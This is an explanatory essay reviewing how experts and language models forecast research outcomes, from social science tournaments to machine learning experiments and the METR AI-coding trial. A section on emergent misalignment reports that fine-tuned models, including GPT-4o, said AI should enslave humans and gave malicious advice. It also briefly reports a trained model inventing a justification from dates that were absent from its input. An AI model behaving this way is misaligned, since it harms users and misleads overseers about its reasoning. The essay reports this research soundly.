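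The pandemic partly explains the poor forecasts. In the first tournament, many teams seem to have started from the latest few data points, which ended in March 2020 and so contained little information about life under covid. Their errors were larger for the first six months than for the next six, although errors normally grow over time, because many measures shifted unusually at first and then started to return to their old levels. The simple rules faced the same shock, though, so the pandemic explains the size of the errors better than it explains the scientists' failure to beat the rules. PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), which covers a sister project, quotes one of that project's researchers calling the tournament results "similarly disappointing".

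About half of the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and they were less accurate than the teams that used past data in a model. Among the teams that built models, those with simpler models did better.

### A language model as forecaster

Language models can also make this kind of forecast. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to forecast 469 effects from 70 survey experiments on 119,330 Americans. In a simple survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents and the survey questions, with or without the message, and asked it to estimate the respondents' answers. The predicted effect was the difference between the estimates with and without the message.

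GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that the model wasn't just recalling papers it had read.

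The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation can be high even when forecasts are too large. If the real effects are 2, 4 and 6 points and the forecasts are 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1, but the forecasts are wrong by 4 points on average. Researchers could correct for the exaggeration by halving every prediction, provided that the same factor applies to the next experiment. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

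The exaggeration may be related to a problem with simulated opinion polls. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. The report covered survey answers, not treatment effects, but simulated people who are too alike could also react too uniformly to a message.

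Megastudies are hard for language models too. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested forecasts on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, where the correlations were lower and similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. An earlier paper, *Can large language models help predict results*, likewise reports that GPT-4 did roughly as well as a group of human experts on a large, complicated behavioural project involving many laboratories.

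### Does expertise improve prediction?

The most direct evidence that expertise does not improve forecasts comes from the typing study, where DellaVigna and Pope compared the 208 academics with one another. Full professors missed by about 16 points more than assistant professors, and associate professors by about 24 more. The least-cited academics were the most accurate. It made little difference whether someone worked in behavioural economics, theory or psychology, or had used Mechanical Turk in their own research. Academics who had written a paper on the topic of a treatment, such as delayed payment, did slightly worse on it, and the data rule out an advantage of more than 9 points. Rushing does not seem to explain the senior academics' larger errors, since the gap was unchanged after accounting for the time and effort people put into the survey.

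The academics had expected the 15 most-cited people in the group to be more accurate than the rest and PhD students to be less accurate, but they were wrong about both.

Cancer researchers showed a similar pattern when they forecast replications. In the survey by Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, the specialists in each topic had an average Brier score of 0.44, worse than the 0.38 of the other cancer researchers.

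However, these comparisons are mostly between similar experts. Nearly all the academics in the typing study came from lists of people active in behavioural or experimental research, so even the least experienced knew the main theories. Everyone saw the same three results, which probably evened out their knowledge further. DellaVigna and Pope also warn that specialists could have a larger advantage in subjects with a lot of institutional detail, such as health insurance, or when forecasters have more than a few minutes.

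A short test identified good forecasters better than a CV did. DellaVigna and Pope tested whether people who did well on the easy 4-cent question also did well on the other treatments. For every 100 points closer a student got on the test question, their error on the others was about 24 points lower, compared with 31 points for Mechanical Turk workers and 10 for academics. DellaVigna and Pope then used the test results, along with information such as confidence and time spent, to select the most promising fifth of the students. Average forecasts from groups of 20 of these students had an error of 76 points, compared with 101 for groups of 20 academics. The best fifth of the Mechanical Turk workers had an error of 81. Selecting among the academics in the same way did not improve accuracy.

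DellaVigna and Pope always fitted the selection rule on one set of forecasters and tested it on another, so the gains do not come from choosing forecasters whose accuracy was already known. But both sets forecast the same treatments, so it is unclear whether the chosen students would also be better at forecasting, say, gym visits.

There is some evidence that expertise helps. The academics in the typing study were clearly better at judging the size of effects, and almost none of them greatly underestimated effects across the board, as many Mechanical Turk workers did. In the social trends tournaments, teams were more accurate if a member had published on the topic or had entered a forecasting competition before, but each of these factors explained 1% or less of the variation in accuracy.

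Experts may also be good at recognising which outcomes can be predicted. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements and asks for the result. About 40% are multiple-choice, 32% ask for an explanation in words, and 28% ask for a number that must fall within an acceptable range. The researchers matched the questions to specialists in 33 subfields, three-quarters of whom had doctorates.

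The specialists were right only about 20% of the time. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would have got 10–13% of the whole set right. But the scoring is strict, because a numerical answer just outside the range counts as completely wrong, whereas a forecaster in the typing study lost very little for missing by a few points.

Each specialist also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on questions they rated 5. Their overall accuracy was about 20%, which is what they would get with 80% accuracy on a fifth of the questions and 5% on the rest. So they can't have given a 5 to much more than a fifth of the questions, unless they were right less than 5% of the time on the others.

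This is compatible with the evidence on confidence, which compares one forecaster with another, while the SciPredict ratings compare one question with another. In the social trends tournaments, confident forecasters were no more accurate than others, and in the typing study confidence was a poor guide to which academics were best. People can be poor judges of whether they are better than their colleagues and still recognise a question that established principles already answer.

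The language models in SciPredict were right 14% to 26% of the time, similar to the specialists. The newest of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, so current models may well do better. Unlike the specialists, the models were no more accurate on questions they rated as more feasible to predict, and got about 20% right at every rating. However, they did better on the questions that the specialists considered predictable.

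## Can researchers tell which machine learning idea will work?

Most of the forecasters discussed so far were social scientists predicting how people would behave. Machine learning researchers must make similar guesses about their own experiments to decide which ideas deserve computing time.

Researchers call the skill behind these guesses research taste. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project to measure it in language models, defines it as "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions" when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. Someone with good taste might predict which of two ideas will score higher, recognise proposals that other experts would favour, or choose useful experiments on a limited budget. People can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, experts who follow the same fashion will agree even if the fashion is wrong, and a researcher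 who predicts badly can still get good results by running small tests and quickly dropping whatever fails.

### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs of ideas

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of prediction, using the pairs of ideas described earlier. To build the pairs, they had a language model extract each conference paper's research goal, methods and scores, then summarise each method without mentioning any results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly or unfairly, so the model summarised those methods from the papers that introduced them. The researchers paired only ideas whose scores appeared in the same paper, because scores from different papers can differ for reasons unrelated to the ideas, such as data preparation. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the original papers. The rate of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking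 to 2.5% in the fourth.

For the human test, the team picked five popular topics in language processing: long texts, alignment (getting models to behave as intended), reasoning, agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) and efficiency. They sampled 6 to 12 pairs from each topic, 45 in all, and recruited five researchers per topic to judge them. The researchers had written 18.6 papers each on average, and their citation counts ranged from 14 to 14,378.

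Each researcher read the goal and the two summaries, chose a winner and wrote down a reason, which took about nine minutes per pair. They received $50 for finishing, so they had no financial reason to be accurate, unlike the traders in the replication markets. The team discarded three of the 225 answers because the researcher had already read both ideas.

The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs. Wen and colleagues also report how well the best judge in each topic did and how often individual judges agreed with the majority. Both figures are higher than the majority's score, but five people flipping coins would also be expected to get above 50% on both measures.

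| Measure | Researchers | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote picks the winner | 48.9% | 50% |
| Best judge in each topic picks the winner | 60.0% | about 69% |
| Judge agrees with the majority of the five | 75.1% | about 69% |

The team identified the best judges by their scores on these same pairs, so the 60% includes their luck. If five people flip coins over nine pairs, the luckiest will get 6.2 right on average, or 69%, which is better than the best researchers did. Some of those researchers may still have real skill, but testing that would require a second set of pairs.

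The agreement figure is also inflated, because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people voted by flipping coins, each would side with the majority 69% of the time on average. The researchers' 75.1% is unlikely to be luck, so they probably shared some opinions about which ideas were promising. But those opinions were no more accurate than coin flips. Wen and colleagues also report that mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled the researchers.

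The 95% interval given earlier for the majority's accuracy, about 34% to 63%, comes from this calculation:

0.489 ± 1.96 × √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45) = 0.489 ± 0.146

If the majority's true accuracy on such pairs were 60%, it would do this badly about one time in 12, and if it were 65%, about one time in 50. The result is therefore strong evidence against high skill on these pairs, but only weak evidence against modest skill.

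The same applies to the comparison with a language model that the team had trained for the task. The model was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%, with an interval of about 50% to 78%), seven more than the researchers. If the model and the researchers made unrelated mistakes, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in seven.

### Were the pairs unusually hard?

Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a challenging subset, although they describe only sampling within the five topics. The pairs do seem to have been harder than average. The trained model was right on 77% of the full test set, so it should have got about 35 of the 45 right. It got 29, and there is only about a 4% chance that it would do that badly or worse by bad luck. One reason may be that language processing is harder to predict than the other fields in the full test set, which are computer vision,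 robotics and general machine learning. Researchers might do better than 48.9% on typical pairs, but nobody has tested this.

The pairs also came only from published comparisons. Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a judge who recognised the established method might have done well by picking the other one. That possible shortcut makes the researchers' score look worse. But such shortcuts may not help much, since GPT-3.5, an older model, reached only 53.7% after the team trained it on the same data.

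The task may also have been harder than the choices researchers face at work because it used published ideas. Most bad ideas never appear in a paper, so the judges rarely saw one. An experienced researcher might be good at spotting bad ideas but unable to rank two reasonable methods. The labels are also imperfect measures of which idea is better, since researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Surveys that collect predictions before a study is published avoid some of these problems.

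Wen and colleagues tested their trained model on unpublished ideas but did not ask people to forecast the results. The ideas came from an earlier study in which language-processing experts and an AI system proposed new ways of prompting models, and other experts carried them out. Each idea took 103 hours on average to carry out, so a reliable forecast could save a lot of work. The model correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from about 47% to 80%.

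### Predicting a model's score

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested researchers on a related task, predicting how well a given language model will do on a given benchmark. They collected results from papers and described the task, the data and the prompting method, but left out the benchmark's name and all results. A forecaster might read about a test in which a model must choose a method for solving differential equations, and then guess the model's accuracy from 0 to 100%.

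Six graduate students and one professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning, each predicted 20 scores.

| Forecaster | Average error (points) | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 19.6 | 0.40 |
| Average score, entered every time | 21.7 | none |
| GPT-5 | 13.6 | 0.69 |

The researchers' errors were about 10% smaller than if they had guessed the average score for every question, although nobody knew that average in advance. The correlation of 0.40 shows that they could tell hard tests from easy ones to some extent, which is more than the majority votes on the 45 pairs showed. But an average error of almost 20 points is too large for most practical purposes, because when the forecast is 60%, the actual score could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

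Seven people are too few to represent a field, and the study could not measure the benefit of averaging forecasts because only one person answered each question. In the typing study, averaging five academics' forecasts cut the error by about a third. Averaging the forecasts of a small group of machine learning researchers might therefore narrow the gap with GPT-5, which beat the individual researchers using the same descriptions.

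GPT-5's accuracy probably didn't come only from having seen the results in training. Across the whole collection, its error was about the same for papers from 2025, after its training data ended, as for older ones. Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 15 points without web search and 14 with it, compared with 25.5 from entering the average.

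### Could anyone have predicted the results?

Language models trained on past results have had success at predicting which ideas will work, which suggests that the descriptions of those ideas contain at least some of the information needed. Randomness in the results may therefore not fully explain why researchers predict badly.

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 6,000 older pairs and their winners, and gave it a system for finding relevant papers. They tested it on pairs with at least one idea published after June 2024, when its training data ended. Accuracy rose from about 52% before training to 77% afterwards. The scoring was stricter for models than for people, because the team showed the model every pair in both orders and counted the pair as wrong if the model changed its answer. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

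The team also checked whether the trained model might be using superficial clues. They had a language model suggest how the ideas the trained model preferred might differ from those it rejected, such as in how specialised or mathematical they are, and kept 289 of these features. On average, the trained model was right 81% of the time when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% of the time when it pointed to the loser. The model may rely on such clues a little, but most of its accuracy doesn't depend on them.

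Much smaller models can also learn the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) went from 20% to 77% accuracy after training on pairs from public leaderboards, again with inconsistent answers counted as wrong. Accuracy rose with the gap between the two ideas on the leaderboard, from 71% at about one standard deviation to about 85% at two or three. This supports the suspicion that published pairs, which often include two strong methods, are a hard test for human judges.

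The 77% score is partly due to the training and test ideas coming from the same leaderboards and years. A version of the model that wrote out its reasoning scored 67% on the test set that Wen and colleagues built. On leaderboards outside language processing, the trained models scored below 50%. That is still well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but it suggests that much of what they learned was specific to language processing. The written reasoning was also sometimes poor. One version began to justify its choices by saying that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

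None of this shows how well people could do with similar practice. The models were trained on thousands of pairs labeled with the answers. Researchers learn from far fewer examples, and they mostly see the results of ideas that somebody thought worth testing. The 25 researchers also got no feedback between questions, so they couldn't learn, for example, that they were too impressed by complicated mathematics.

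### Agreeing with other experts

Some tests of research taste don't involve outcomes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well language models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It estimated that human experts would score 77% on this task, but that score doesn't show how well they can tell which ideas will work.

The team used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety system's designers had not thought to test. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the "right" answer in this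 benchmark is whichever proposal a particular researcher preferred.

At first, researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68%, but only for judgements that researchers reported making with strong confidence. For the final benchmark of 92 comparisons, Baig and colleagues kept only those where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

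They then estimated human accuracy by checking these preferences against the other discussion pair's scores. For each proposal, they drew one of that pair's two scores at random. Leaving out ties, the preferred proposal had the higher score 77% of the time. The team thinks this slightly understates agreement, because people use a five-point scale differently. But the figure applies only to comparisons that somebody found clear-cut, and the ten researchers disagreed about most of the others.

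The recorded discussions help to explain why. About 23% of the disagreements arose because researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% were about how much weight to give importance, novelty and the chance of success, and 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. An experiment could settle many of the disagreements about facts, but not how much researchers should value novelty.

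The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while most models were close to chance. A model could score higher by learning the researchers' tastes, including any mistaken ones. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with a similar limitation. It contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. Reviewers may well judge soundness accurately, but a sound method can still fail to improve anything.

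### Choosing experiments that pay off

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured taste by what researchers achieved with a fixed budget. The study had eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and 24 experts who had recently worked at places including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. The experts read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

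The experts and the competing language models described each experiment in words, and a separate AI system implemented it, ran it and reported the score. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and participants could run only one experiment at a time. They could see a validation score after each experiment, but a separate test score that they never saw determined their final result.

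The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs for a given score / computing time the model needs for the same score

The multiplier is the time an expert takes to reach a score divided by the time the model takes, so if the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This compares the model with the best human attempt on each task, and the typical expert would have done worse. Jaffe and Sherburn report large differences between people.

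The study doesn't report how often the experts' ideas worked, but a comparison with weaker models shows that the best experts were skilled. OpenAI's o1, a leading model when it came out in 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the best experts could match its final score with about 7% of its computing time. Both used the same AI system to write their code, so the difference came from what they chose to try and what they learned from it. The model often did little more than adjust the settings of its first working solution.

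People can be good at this and still do no better than chance on the 45 pairs. One difference is that the experts got feedback, and they worked in ways that don't require a good forecast of which idea will work. In the expert runs, people proposed about 49 experiments each, roughly twice as many as the strongest models, and cancelled about five of them partway through. The best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. They also usually changed one thing at a time.

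Trying many versions of a solution requires fast, cheap experiments. Scoring a solution in TasteVal typically took less than ten minutes. A team training a very large model can't try 49 versions of it, so the team depends more on predicting results, or on small experiments similar enough to the large one to be informative. Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem to solve, so the study didn't test whether the experts could have picked an important one.

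### Experiments that only language models predicted

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly, but only with language models. They asked the models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 of the earlier runs, including some experiments that the human experts had proposed. They gave the models the task, the description of the experiment and the results of earlier experiments in the same run.

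As in the social trends tournaments, the error measure divides each miss by the average past change, here between consecutive scores earlier in the run. It also caps the result at 2. Predicting no change from the last score gave an error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster could not reach zero, because the same experiment produces slightly different scores each time. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that the lowest possible error was at least 0.211. The best models' error was about halfway between that minimum and the error from predicting no change. A similar test of the 24 experts would have shown whether people who choose experiments well can also predict their results.

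In models, predicting results may be linked to choosing good experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and it became about 1.4 times as efficient with its computing time. But the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be noise. The model also read more widely in this version of the test, which could also explain some of the gain.

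Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, also had no human forecasters. They used eight past contests from the data science website Kaggle, such as identifying dog breeds from photos and predicting taxi fares. For each contest, they started from a middling solution and had three language models propose changes, asking for half to improve the score and half to make it worse. The changes meant to make it worse still had to be ones a competent researcher might suggest in good faith. After dropping failed runs and unusable answers, they had 269 changes with measured results.

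Five models then predicted the score after each edit. They saw the current score, the full code and the exact edit, but not whether the edit was supposed to help. Because the contests use different scoring scales, Bansal and colleagues divided each score change by the standard deviation of score changes on the same task. The last column below is derived from the two columns before it.

| Model | Right direction | Share of variance explained (R²) | Average predicted change when the score rose by 1 | Average actual change when the model predicted a rise of 1 |
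|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

A model that explains half the variance in results can still be useful for choosing ideas. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, the average gain from choosing a model's top-ranked idea is √R² times the gain from choosing the best one, with both gains measured from the average idea. Opus 5.5, with an R² of 0.49, would get 70% of the possible gain, and even Kimi K3 would get 36%.

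All five models underestimated large changes. When a score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. Even a sensible forecaster will usually underestimate extreme results, because they are often due partly to luck or details that nobody could foresee. A decision-maker needs to know how large a change to expect from a given prediction. The last column gives that figure, which is R² divided by the number in the column before it. When Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of one standard deviation, the average rise was about 0.8, so its forecasts were a little too bold.

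Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 explained 94% of the variance in the results for a contest on spotting toxic comments, but only 39% for dog breeds. In the dog breed task, GPT-6 Astra was asked for a harmful change and suggested a tenfold increase in a setting that stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.3 standard deviations, but it rose by 1. The team ran each experiment only once, so some surprises may be due to chance. The runs lasted no more than 15 minutes, and none involved training a large language model.

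The 82% here is not comparable to the 48.9% for the 25 language-processing researchers. The models judged small code changes that they could read in full, and half of those changes were designed to fail. The researchers compared summaries of whole methods, most of them good enough to publish. In SciPredict, specialists and language models answered the same questions about natural science experiments and had similar accuracy. For machine learning experiments, the closest equivalents are the 45 pairs and the 140 benchmark scores. The models did better on both, though their lead on the pairs may be luck.

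## Predictions collected before a study was published

A few research teams ask colleagues to predict a result before releasing it. Unlike the judges in Wen and colleagues' study, these forecasters can't have already seen the paper. Two cases from 2025 concern AI. One team tested whether AI tools help programmers work faster, and another trained language models on harmful data. In both cases, the results were very different from what the experts predicted.

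### Would AI tools speed up programmers?

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial they ran for the research organisation METR. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

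Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to rush.

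The main measure was the change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

While the trial was running, METR asked 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists to forecast this result. The machine learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities. Both groups read a detailed description of the trial, including the size and age of each project. METR offered most of the forecasters up to $50 for an accurate forecast.

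| Forecast | Change in working time | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 58 |
| Machine learning experts | −38% | 57 |
| Developers, before doing the tasks | −24% | 43 |
| Developers, looking back afterwards | −20% | 39 |
| "AI makes no difference" | 0% | 19 |
| Measured result | +19% | |

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the machine learning experts' prediction was off by 40 percentage points. Predicting no effect would have been much more accurate, and the experts' knowledge of AI gave them no advantage over the economists.

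All 88 experts were forecasting the same quantity, so the trial tests their forecasts against only one outcome. It is good evidence that experts overestimated AI coding tools in this setting in early 2025, but it can't show how often they are wrong about experiments in general.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. AI also didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time. Like the Mechanical Turk workers who forecast the typing experiment, they were better at ranking than at estimating the size of an effect.

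### What METR has found since

A new trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI, and METR believes the true speedup was probably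 larger than it measured.

If so, the experts' forecast of a 38% saving may have been wrong partly because it was too early. But METR has no reliable measurement of the current effect. METR (2026) analyzed its own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that AI made seven people 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for in January 2026. It treats those figures as a soft upper limit, because doing some tasks in a tenth of the time does not mean people create ten times as much value.

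Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question.

These are self-reports, and the developers in the first trial still believed afterward that AI had saved them 20% of their time, when it had slowed them down. METR's staff, who knew about that mistake, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check public work for two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

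### A result that surprised AI safety researchers

The other forecast was about how a model's behaviour would change. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The team named this effect emergent misalignment.

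*On Emergent Misalignment*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Evans on a survey that his team ran before publishing. The team gave AI safety researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible outcomes, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially that the models mentioned Hitler and expressed hostility to humans.

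This design prevents people from guessing the answer from the question, but ratings of surprise are not probabilities, so they can't produce a Brier score. The ratings for the real results also mean little on their own, because a cautious person might call everything surprising. A fair test would check whether the researchers found the real results more surprising than the ones that never happened.

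Someone could also have guessed the main result without understanding it. The effect disappeared when the team trained models on secure code, or when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A milder version appeared in models trained to produce numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Evans argued that a good theory should explain most of these findings, not just the main one.

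Later work makes it less clear how wrong the respondents were. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models, both very large, so a prediction of no consistent effect would have been right for the other ten. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training also produced misalignment, but that the effect was very sensitive to details of the training data. For example, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because their answers differed in length from the bad ones. A forecaster who knew only the general idea of the experiment could not have foreseen such details.

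### Predicting reviewers and colleagues

Researchers also predict one another's decisions, and errors in these predictions are much weaker evidence about their scientific judgement. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance. They told respondents that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median estimate across 9,907 answers was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

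Estimates up to 35% were close to the actual acceptance rates. Above 35%, papers with higher estimates were no more likely to be accepted. The average Brier score was 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women, both far worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every paper. Predicting the 21% figure for every paper would have scored about 0.2.

Some of the error was unavoidable because reviewing is partly random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes an experiment in which the organisers gave 10% of the papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. If a paper's chance of acceptance is *p*, two equally strict committees will disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who knows *p* exactly will have an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), half the probability of disagreement. So even an author who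 knew *p* exactly would have scored about 0.115, and most of the gap between that and 0.4 came from the authors' own judgement.

But the authors had already run their experiments and knew the results, so their mistake was about how reviewers would respond. Reviewers can reject a paper whose results are correct because they find it dull or hard to follow. The authors may not have misjudged their papers' quality. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher about two times in three. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed 32% of the time. Authors may also have exaggerated their chances in case reviewers saw their answers, although Rastogi and colleagues had promised them privacy.

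*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) collected predictions of colleagues' opinions rather than experimental results. The survey asked researchers in language processing whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what share of their peers would agree. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Most were academics.

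| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense | 49% | 51% |

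Respondents knew that the question about understanding divided the field, but they greatly overestimated support for scaling. The mix of respondents could explain some of the gaps between predicted and actual answers, but not all. For example, 68% of respondents from industry and 85% of academics wanted more use of other disciplines, both well above the prediction. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 points, although the differences between confidence levels were small.

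Someone who predicted 47% support for scaling misjudged their colleagues' opinions, which don't determine whether scaling works. Such mistakes can still affect research. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic because they wrongly think the field doesn't value it.

### Surveys that start with a surprise

Published surveys of predictions may not be a fair sample of experiments, because researchers have more reason to check whether others expected a strange result than an ordinary one. The emergent misalignment team already had its results when it asked others for predictions. Betley explained that they had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. The models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the team tested whether this was true and found that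 it was.

Experts can look much worse at prediction than they are if teams are more likely to survey them when results are surprising. Suppose experts correctly predict the results of 80 out of 100 experiments. Ten of the 20 teams with surprising results run a survey, but only four of the other 80 teams do. Experts would be right in 4 of the 14 published surveys, or 29%, although their true success rate was 80%.

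METR's trial is less open to this objection. Its staff told the experts that the trial was only partway through and that they didn't know the result themselves. DellaVigna and Pope's typing experiment is also less open to the objection. Even so, readers are more likely to hear about forecasts that failed. METR's trial would probably have attracted less attention if AI had saved the developers 38% of their time.

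### Why results look obvious afterwards

When no predictions were collected beforehand, people tend to think, mistakenly, that they could have predicted the result, which psychologists call hindsight bias. According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, one review found more than 800 articles about it, on subjects including medical diagnosis, elections and accident investigations.

Researchers often measure hindsight bias by recording people's answers, telling them the correct answers and then asking what they originally said. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of guessing how many muscles people use for talking. Someone might guess 30, learn that the answer is 72, and later remember a guess closer to 72. The bias occurs even when researchers ask people to ignore the correct answer. *Can knowledge of election results change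 recall of our predictions?* describes two possible explanations. Learning the outcome may disrupt people's memory of their original judgement, or they may reconstruct that judgement by starting from the outcome and not adjusting far enough.

In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them than before, yet they remembered their earlier expectations as closer to what happened than they had been. People can therefore be surprised by a result and still misremember what they predicted.

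After the emergent misalignment results came out, several people on Twitter called them unsurprising, but Evans could cite researchers who had not expected them. This doesn't prove that any particular commenter was wrong about what they had expected, since few had written down a prediction.

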